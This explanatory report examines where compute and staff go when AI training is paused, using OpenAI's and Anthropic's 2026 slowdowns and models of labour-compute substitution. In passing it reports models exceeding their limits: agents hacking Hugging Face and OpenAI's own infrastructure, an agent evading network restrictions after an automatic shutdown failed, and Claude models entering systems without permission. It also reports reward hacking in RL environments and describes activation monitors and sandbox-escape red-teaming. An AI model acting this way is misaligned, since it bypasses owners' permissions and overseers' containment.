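# Where computing power and effort go when AI training is paused or slowed

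## What is displaced when a training run is paused?

A training run is a continuous computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. A company may pause a run because of a safety or security problem, or because a government orders it to. The chips, engineers and money remain available, and how much the pause slows the development of more capable AI depends on how they are used instead. Displacement is the shift of restricted computing power or effort to another method, time, company or place.

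In 2026, OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, a decision that 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* calls expensive. The same year, Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

### How a company divides its compute

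Engineers measure computing power, or compute for short, in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. In the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards it for succeeding. Engineers also run many smaller experiments to find out which ideas to try in a full-size run, and they use existing models to generate training data. All of this is commonly called capability research, which means any work meant to make future models more capable. Inference means running a trained model, for customers or inside the company. Safety research also needs chips, for instance to test a model for dangerous abilities.

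Companies rarely disclose how much of their computing power goes to research and development (R&D) and how much to inference. The best outside estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. It put OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $5 billion for R&D compute and $1.8 billion for inference, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The $5 billion is uncertain because part of it comes from a reported $1 billion of research compute that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years and doubled the figure. The documents also dated from September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection.

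Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 90 to 165 days and by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The final runs cost roughly $500 million in total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put this at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, or about 7% of its compute spending including inference. The rest of the R&D spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and similar work.

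Because one company in one year might be unrepresentative, Denain and Wu repeated the estimate for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

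These are shares of spending, which understate the final run's share of computation. A final run keeps its chips busy almost continuously, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation. Denain and Wu also count pretraining and the later training stages of a final run together, so their figures don't show how much compute halting RL alone would free. Neither estimate lists safety research separately.

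The split of compute between research and serving customers has changed since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at about half R&D and half inference. For Anthropic in the same year, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate $4.1 billion of R&D compute and $2.7 billion of inference, but calls these estimates somewhat speculative. Anthropic's share-listing documents, filed in October 2026, are more reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used them to calculate that serving customers took at most 27% of an $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, while at least 66% went to training, research and the company's internal use of its model Claude, categories that the accounts do not separate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will eventually give 35% of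 its compute to experiments and another 20% to generating data.

Pausing one final training run can leave most of a company's capability research untouched. The company also has plenty of related work for the freed chips.

### Why the chips seldom stand idle

Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity even if it pauses a training run. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and according to Tom's Hardware, its contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay a minimum regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays a Reuters report that about 80% of at least $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A lease of Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is one of the easier commitments to leave, but even there Anthropic must give 90 days' notice once an initial period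 has ended, so a six-week pause would be over before the notice period was.

A six-week pause in a training run of the size Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 would free 40 to 100 million chip-hours, worth about $80 million to $200 million at the typical price of $2 an hour. Nobody can store unused chip-hours, and each new generation of chips lowers the value of the old one. Giving up the capacity and getting it back later is hardly practical either, because Epoch AI estimates a wait of about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips and one to two years for a new data centre.

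There is also nearly always another job waiting. Anthropic states in its filing that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and that it runs all its compute as one shared pool. The switch can be quick. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic was using part of a cluster of a million Amazon chips for training in the evenings, then pausing those runs during the day when customers returned.

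Chips move more easily from training to inference than back again. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and exchange results constantly, so a slow chip or connection holds up the others. Customers' requests are mostly independent of one another and can run on a mix of chips. This difference probably helps explain why SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with over 220,000 chips of several types, to Anthropic, a direct rival that wanted it mainly for serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* presents the mixture of chips as a possible key reason for the deal. Engineers can also divide a cluster wired for one enormous run among many small jobs, though much of its expensive network is then little used.

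People and data are harder to move than chips. A specialist in pretraining can help with RL, but for some time will be slower at it than colleagues who have only worked on RL. Pretraining uses huge amounts of text, while RL uses tasks with checkable outcomes, so data collected for one is of limited use for the other. Effort still shifts to other work when a training run is paused, but that work is less productive than the work it replaces.

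### Five decisions that go by the name of a pause

How much compute comes free depends on what exactly stops, and public discussion uses "pause" and "slowdown" for quite different decisions.

| What stops | What goes on | Compute set free |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | Other runs, experiments, inference | The chips of that run |
| One training stage, such as all RL | Other stages, experiments, inference | The chips of every run in that stage |
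| All capability research | Inference, safety research | Training, experiments and data generation |
| Internal use of a new model | Training, and research with older models | The chips that would have run the model for staff |
| Public release of a new model | Training, experiments and internal use | The chips that would have served the model to customers |

Only a halt to a run, to a stage or to all capability research restricts training. Even a halt to all capability research leaves today's models in service. 80,000 Hours points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

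A ban on internal use lets every training run continue but keeps a new model away from the company's researchers. This takes away some of their labour, because AI models now do part of the work of AI research. Holding back a public release has even less effect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count it as slowing AI at all, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. They might even grow slightly faster if the company gives its researchers the chips it had set aside for customers.

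Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying training runs but not research produces a "software overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods that go unused until the next permitted run adopts them all at once. He would prefer a cap on the compute a company may use for AI R&D, which requires that outsiders can check how the company uses its chips.

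### Method, time and place

Freed compute can return to capability research in three ways. A company can move chips from a halted pretraining run to RL or small experiments. It can also change the order of its work, doing experiments this month that it had planned for the autumn, then giving the postponed run extra chips after the pause. Or the work can move to a rival that rents the chips, hires the staff or wins the customers. There is a good deal of room for work to move to rivals, because the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

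Three quantities keep the accounts straight. The displacement share is the fraction of the freed compute or effort that returns to capability research somewhere. The offset corrects this for quality:

Offset = displacement share × productivity of the displaced work relative to the stopped work

Net delay = length of the pause × (1 − offset)

In a hypothetical example, a company pauses a training run for six weeks, which frees 20 units of compute. Of these, 12 go back to capability research, where each unit yields half as much progress as it would have in the run. The displacement share is 12/20, or 0.6, and the offset is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The net delay is therefore 70% of six weeks, or 4.2 weeks. If all 20 units had gone back to capability research and been as productive there as in the run, the pause would have caused no net delay.

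The other 8 units go to customers or to safety research. They are also displaced, but they do not reduce the delay, and some advocates of slowing down want this shift. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe a slowdown as inducing companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

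Leakage is the increase in capability research that a restriction causes outside its scope, divided by the reduction it achieves where it applies. Suppose that 4 of the 12 returning units went to a rival who rented the chips, and the other 8 stayed in the company. The company has then cut its own capability research by 12 units and the rival has added 4, so leakage, counted in plain compute, is one third. Leakage can also occur when a rival receives nothing that the pause freed, for example if it sees an opening and orders more compute of its own.

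This analysis assumes that the paused run was limiting progress, which may often be untrue. If late safety tests would have held up the finished model for two weeks anyway, two weeks of the pause can pass without delaying its release, and the true delay is shorter than the formula gives. The spending figures make this plausible, because a company that uses nine tenths of its R&D compute for something other than final runs may well be limited more by a lack of tested ideas than by time on its largest cluster. In that case, the freed chips help with the main shortage by testing more ideas.

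The productivity figure also varies. A company that divides its compute sensibly will already have moved chips between training and experiments until one more chip was worth about the same in both. The first chips moved from a halted run to experiments should therefore lose little productivity. Later ones lose more, as researchers run out of good experiments and specialists to run them. On this reasoning, a short halt to one modest run has a high offset, and the offset falls as the pause takes in more of the company's compute.

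## What did the AI companies do with their chips and staff when they slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI slowed its training twice in 2026, first in July and August and again in September. Anthropic moved staff to security work in the spring, paused part of its reinforcement learning in the summer and postponed a pretraining run in November. Neither company ever stopped all capability research. A partial account published by OpenAI suggests that most of the compute it withdrew from one model during the first slowdown went to other models. Anthropic has given numbers for staff but none for compute.

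### OpenAI in July and August

In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which models run code during training. It also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters. This sharply reduced RL, because many RL tasks require a model to run code. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity".

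OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each job separately before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI told newsletter readers that it had not paused all research, training or customer products.

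OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted it on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI has not said when the large run began or was due to begin, so the length of the delay is unclear. It was 39 days if the run stopped on 20 July, or about ten if the run was due to start just before 18 August, when OpenAI announced the hold.

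The chip figures relate to a further restriction in the middle of this period. On 7 August, OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without human help, which OpenAI's safety rules call a "Critical" capability. From then on, Astra could run only in more secure research environments, and many jobs were not ready to move there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares how many chips different models received for RL. In the week after 7 August, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the fall, so the total hardly changed.

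The number of chips doing RL fell 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose 17.2% for other models. The rise could replace most of the fall only because the other models already had far more chips, about three quarters of the total by these figures. For every 100 chips doing RL before the change, Astra-class models would have gone from about 25 to 10 and the others from about 75 to 88. OpenAI considers this consistent with a switch to other models, and its researchers also described finding new uses for chips that the restrictions had freed.

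If all the extra work on other models was capability research, the displacement share was about 0.85. The share would be lower if some of that work was safety testing, which used most of Astra-class RL's chips between 20 July and 6 August. But the missing 15% may have gone to pretraining experiments, which the figures exclude, so the share could also be higher. OpenAI was also still restarting jobs it had stopped in July, so part of the increase in work on other models might have happened without the new restrictions on Astra. Chip counts also don't measure how much the work on other models contributed to progress, so the offset could be well below 85%.

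The July shutdown was harder for researchers to work around than the August restriction because it affected every advanced model that needed to run code. In August, they could switch from Astra to a model with fewer restrictions. Consistent with this, OpenAI's figures show that RL compute dropped in July and held steady after 7 August. The figures don't show whether the chips taken off RL in July stood idle or were used for pretraining, customers or something else.

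Some compute did go to safety. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs (alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended) to the secure environments first, and it expanded its monitoring. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to larger AI systems, which examine what the model has done. OpenAI estimated that this takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If the chips for both come from a fixed pool, the monitored work has to shrink by about a sixth. The monitoring covers all RL and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August it has also covered all use of Astra with tools. It will continue to use compute after the pause, for as long as OpenAI keeps it in place.

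OpenAI has not said how many people changed roles. Its research teams had to rebuild their workflows for the new environments, so some researchers spent part of the slowdown on security whether or not their roles formally changed. The company was also losing senior safety staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the recent departures of its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two former leaders of safety or alignment teams.

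OpenAI released Astra to customers soon afterwards, on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had built it on its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but the runs it held back longest were the larger RL runs for future versions.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. Axios reported that, in her view, pacing means companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than aiming for a fixed delay. On that view, moving chips to other models would matter little as long as those models also met the standards.

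### OpenAI in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise was trying to find obscure information without internet access. It got around the network restrictions and sent requests to an outside chatbot. NDTV Profit reported that the automatic shutdown failed and that staff stopped the exercise by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI halted that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models.

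The September halt went further than the August pause because it included testing and internal use. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. If researchers had to work without their best agents during the halt, OpenAI lost research labour as well as training time.

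The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes an October statement in which OpenAI says it resumed RL training and internal inference for its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The 11 days start with the incident on 20 September, but OpenAI decided on the wider halt only after that, so most of the affected work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

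OpenAI used the time to test its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed after OpenAI had fixed the flaws. These tests needed chips, though probably far fewer than the halted training. Because the halt applied only to the most capable models, researchers could again have switched to weaker ones. OpenAI has not published chip figures for September that would show whether they did.

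### Anthropic in the spring and summer

Anthropic moved staff to security months before it disclosed any incidents of its own. In early April, it concluded that its model Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its defences weren't keeping up with its growing use of agents. It redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer.

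Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates these moves to the spring, before the pauses that followed the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the moves and the pauses together, which makes them look like a single response. The timing matters when estimating the effect of the summer pauses, because most of the engineers had probably returned to their products by then. Even if they hadn't, their absence would have delayed new features more than new models. The researchers who left pretraining and RL matter more for capability research, but Anthropic has not said how many there were.

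Anthropic's RL also slowed in the spring. An RL environment consists of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a rule for scoring the results. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and some let a model earn rewards by cheating. In February, it threw away three days of training on one model after noticing signs of such cheating. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. The staff responsible for these environments tested and repaired existing ones, and Anthropic flagged more than 10% for faults such as broken tasks.

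Anthropic did this because it had found that cheating in training can make a model behave badly elsewhere. A model also learns little of use from a task that is broken or that it can cheat at, so the repairs probably made later training more productive. If so, some of the effort Anthropic moved to safety also helped capability research.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission during security tests. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused training of unreleased models in higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. It told Axios it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments where it runs models. By 31 August, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments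 still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

These pauses may have freed few chips. A training run can draw on many environments at once, so Anthropic could have removed the risky ones and kept training the model on the rest with the same hardware. Still, Anthropic wrote that "the majority of RL has resumed", which suggests that a considerable part had stopped. It has not said how much compute the paused environments had been using or what it used the chips for instead.

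Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to build AI safely. He wanted time to protect the new model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied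 with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

Smaller-scale work continues in the meantime. Amodei wrote in a footnote that this work would make up for some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* (in Russian).

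Postponing a training run disrupts a company less than interrupting one that has already started. Unless Anthropic had reserved new capacity for the run, its chips were already doing other work in early November and could continue. Customers were waiting for compute, so the company probably left few chips idle. It has not said how it divided the six weeks of computing time between experiments, RL, safety research and customers.

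Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. The pause delayed some launches and may have left the company with even more compute for research.

The staff moves are better documented. Before the announcement, Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that most came from the RL, pretraining and inference teams. More than 100 others were now following, and Constantin reported that they included several of the most senior people working on capabilities. Many of these employees had been doing capability research, unlike the product engineers who moved in April, so their absence should slow new models more directly.

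The staff's new work included finding and fixing security flaws. Anthropic says it has dealt with more than 18,000 of them. The company has also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Claude helps write the replacements, so some compute has moved to security along with the staff.

Anthropic has not published the size of the teams or a date for people to return, so it is hard to estimate how much research it lost through these moves. AI also does some of the work those people left. Weeks before the announcement, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A team that loses a few members but keeps its AI agents may therefore lose a smaller share of its output than of its staff, although Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research.

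### The dispute over the six weeks

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, and readers disagreed about whether to believe it. One commenter, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models, in which case it would have spent the following weeks on post-training (RL and the other stages after pretraining) anyway. Another commenter was suspicious because the six weeks end around when the new US Congress takes its seats, and Amodei was asking Congress for legislation.

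Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic had planned to start in November. Large projects often slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or disappointing experiments, and a company could later describe such a slip as caution. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such small gaps give a company reason to avoid a real delay, but they also make announcing a delay more impressive.

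A third commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably speak out if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. This is a good argument against the idea that the announcement was invented outright, since many people inside a company know when its next big training run is due. The argument is weaker against exaggeration, because employees would have nothing clear to expose if the November date was always tentative.

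Anthropic also had a legal reason to be truthful. Its shares had been trading publicly since 19 November, according to Profile.ru, and a listed company that misleads investors can be sued. But this too is stronger evidence against an invented delay than against an exaggerated one, because the announcement would be accurate even if Anthropic had only a tentative plan to start in November.

The staff moves are the best evidence that the slowdown was more than a new label for an existing schedule. RogerDearnaley, another commenter, pointed out that Anthropic was also taking researchers away from capability work, which is a sacrifice. He added that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic risked less by waiting than Amodei implied when he compared it with its rivals.

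The sceptics and their critics could both be partly right. Anthropic may have planned to start in November, postponed the run for the reasons Amodei gave, and used the chips for post-training in the meantime. The delay would then be real but would have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks of progress. Outsiders may eventually find out, because Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts whose access resembles an employee's. If they can see the earlier training schedule and the records of chip use from November to January, they could establish the original start date and how the freed compute was used.

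## Can smaller experiments and other methods replace a paused run?

A company that pauses a pretraining run can still use the freed chips to make its models more capable. It can give an existing model more RL, let it compute for longer on each question, train one model on another's outputs, improve its training data, or look for better algorithms in small experiments. How far these methods make up for the paused run depends mainly on whether gains found in small experiments carry over to large runs, and on how well human or automated research labour can replace compute.

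### What the other methods can add

More RL is probably the easiest substitute to start, because it builds on an existing model. RL is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on chosen tasks or data. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined three model families whose fine-tuning used less than a tenth of the original training compute. Fine-tuning could still raise test scores considerably, especially on narrow tasks such as mathematics. But they describe it as generally accepted that fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's general abilities and adds little to them. That view predates RL runs as large as the one OpenAI held back in August 2026, so it may understate what RL can do now. RL also needs a steady supply of sound tasks, and in the spring Anthropic could not check its own tasks fast enough.

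A model often gives better answers if it computes for longer when answering (inference), for example by writing out more steps of reasoning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than the most economical amount can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, extra inference can make up for even larger cuts in training compute, but it takes proportionally more inference to do so. A company pays for training once but for extra inference with every question, so long computation is practical for a few valuable problems, including the company's own research, but far too expensive for millions of customers.

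In distillation, a company trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The same paper estimates that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can save up to about 90% of the training compute. Distillation helps most when a better teacher is available, which is one reason Chinese developers can follow American ones so closely. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so it mainly gets smaller versions of what it already has. These free some chips because they take less compute to serve.

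Better data can also reduce the compute a model needs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate, drawn from earlier studies, that advances in data selection had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by at most a factor of three. They left it out of their totals because they considered it too uncertain. Better pretraining data helps only once a model trains on it, so most of the benefit has to wait for the next run.

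### Do gains from small experiments carry over to large runs?

Better algorithms let a company reach the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If researchers could get such gains from small experiments and use them in small models, halting the large runs would hardly matter.

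Gundlach and colleagues tested this with models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They removed modern features one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Together, these features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding other innovations from the research literature brought the total to less than a factor of 100, far below 22,000. The savings also overlapped, so making all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement over an older design, compared with the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

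Most of the missing improvement seems to come from algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. The other example is a better way to divide a run's compute between a bigger model and more data. The two account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

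Small experiments also misled researchers about how to divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size faster than the amount of data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later studies traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original experiments. The difference hardly mattered at that size but grew in larger runs.

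Gundlach and colleagues trained models thousands of times smaller than the ones companies sell today, so their figures for large runs are also extrapolations. Their finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported than any specific estimate of how large that advantage is.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and uses two formulas to show why it matters. Let C be a model's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Researchers usually assume

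C = A × T

so that doubling A doubles C. In an extreme case of progress that depends on scale, the formula is instead

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Doubling A to 20 leaves C at 100, because there isn't enough training compute to use the better algorithm. If T then doubles as well, C jumps to 400. In a world like this, experiments during a pause could produce excellent algorithms that make no difference until the next large run.

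The same paper raises another possible reading of the evidence, which is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected ever more compute and looked for such algorithms. If a restriction lasted for years, they would have good reason to look for methods that work at a smaller scale, as Chinese companies have had under chip export controls. In a six-week pause, a company expects to resume and has little reason to change direction, so its small experiments mostly raise the value of the postponed run.

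### How well can labour replace compute?

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. A common one for research is

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is research compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily labour can replace compute. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of compute limits output however much labour is added.

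Suppose K, L and Y all start at 1, α is 0.5, and a restriction then halves compute. The table shows the resulting output for different values of σ.

| σ | ρ | Labour unchanged | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 0.70 | 1.8 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 2.2 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 3.7 | No ceiling |

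With ten times the labour, output is slightly below its original level if σ is 0.5 and almost four times that level if σ is 2. A tenfold rise is plausible now that AI does part of the research. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated from internal data that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of this speedup came from AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

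If labour stays the same, though, σ hardly matters. Output falls by about 30% for every value in the table except 0. No company can multiply its research labour by ten in six weeks, so σ matters much more for a restriction lasting years than for a short pause.

The table is also based on the assumption that the restriction reduces compute for research. A pause in pretraining alone increases it, because the freed chips can run experiments. If a tenth of a company's R&D compute moves from a halted run to experiments, experiment compute rises by a ninth. With unchanged labour and α at 0.5, research output rises by about 5%, unless σ is close to 0. Over six weeks, that equals roughly two extra days of research.

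More research output does not speed up progress in proportion either, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with an exponent, λ, on research output. If λ were 0.5, the output of 3.7 in the table would make progress only about 1.9 times as fast as before.

### What is known about σ

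*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) set σ to 1 in its main model, then tested how much its results depended on that assumption. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they call the first empirical estimate for frontier AI research. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, starting in 2014 for DeepMind and ending in 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labour and compute are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They did, and the first version of the work estimated σ at 2.58.

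Whitfill and Wu got the opposite result when they instead measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest training run it could run. They tried this measure because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies did not replace them with staff. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the margin of error easily includes 0, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

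Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second version, with many reservations. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio of research to training compute, reported for OpenAI in 2024, to every company and year. The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the estimate near 0, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed. One critic calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, and pointed out that the company had spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024. An error like this would change the estimate of σ if it grew over time, but not if it were by the same factor every year.

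They later redid the higher estimate to allow for better algorithms, which make experiments cheaper even when chips cost the same. They assumed that algorithms become twice as efficient every eight months. If compute was getting cheaper faster than chip prices fell, companies were responding less strongly to each fall in price, so the correction should pull the estimate down towards 1, but not below it. The estimate near 0 does not change, because better algorithms make the largest runs and the experiments cheaper at the same rate. The two versions still give different answers on whether labour can replace compute.

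Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He starts from estimates for the rest of the economy, including a study of American manufacturing that put σ for labour and capital at 0.7. If that value held for AI research, with α at 0.5, even unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers could make progress only about six times as fast with today's compute. Davidson finds a limit below ten implausible because such researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every part of the software more efficient, while factories offer fewer such opportunities.

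He also disputes that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck for algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a good argument against a σ of 0. It is weaker against 0.5 or 0.7, because companies were also hiring rapidly and may have learned to get more from small experiments. Davidson's own range is based on his judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he presents it as a rough note.

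*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiment compute alone, with no contribution from labour, and calls this assumption contestable. The paper measures AI by its time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long they take a person. In the paper's model, halving the growth of compute for training and experiments together also halves the growth of the time horizon. A pause in pretraining that moves chips to experiments would leave algorithmic progress intact or speed it up slightly.

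Values of σ a little below 1 fit Davidson's arguments and lie between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, but nobody has measured σ well enough to exclude 0.5 or 2. This uncertainty is serious for a long restriction on all research compute, but for the pauses of 2026 it matters less than the fact that most research continued.

### Why a six-week delay might cost two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has estimated how long Anthropic's postponed pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median delay of only two to three days from six weeks without pretraining, if research continues. He and his colleagues think their model slightly understates the delay.

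Their model belongs to a family that, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, divides AI research into many tasks and follows how many of them AI can do. It measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

Effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

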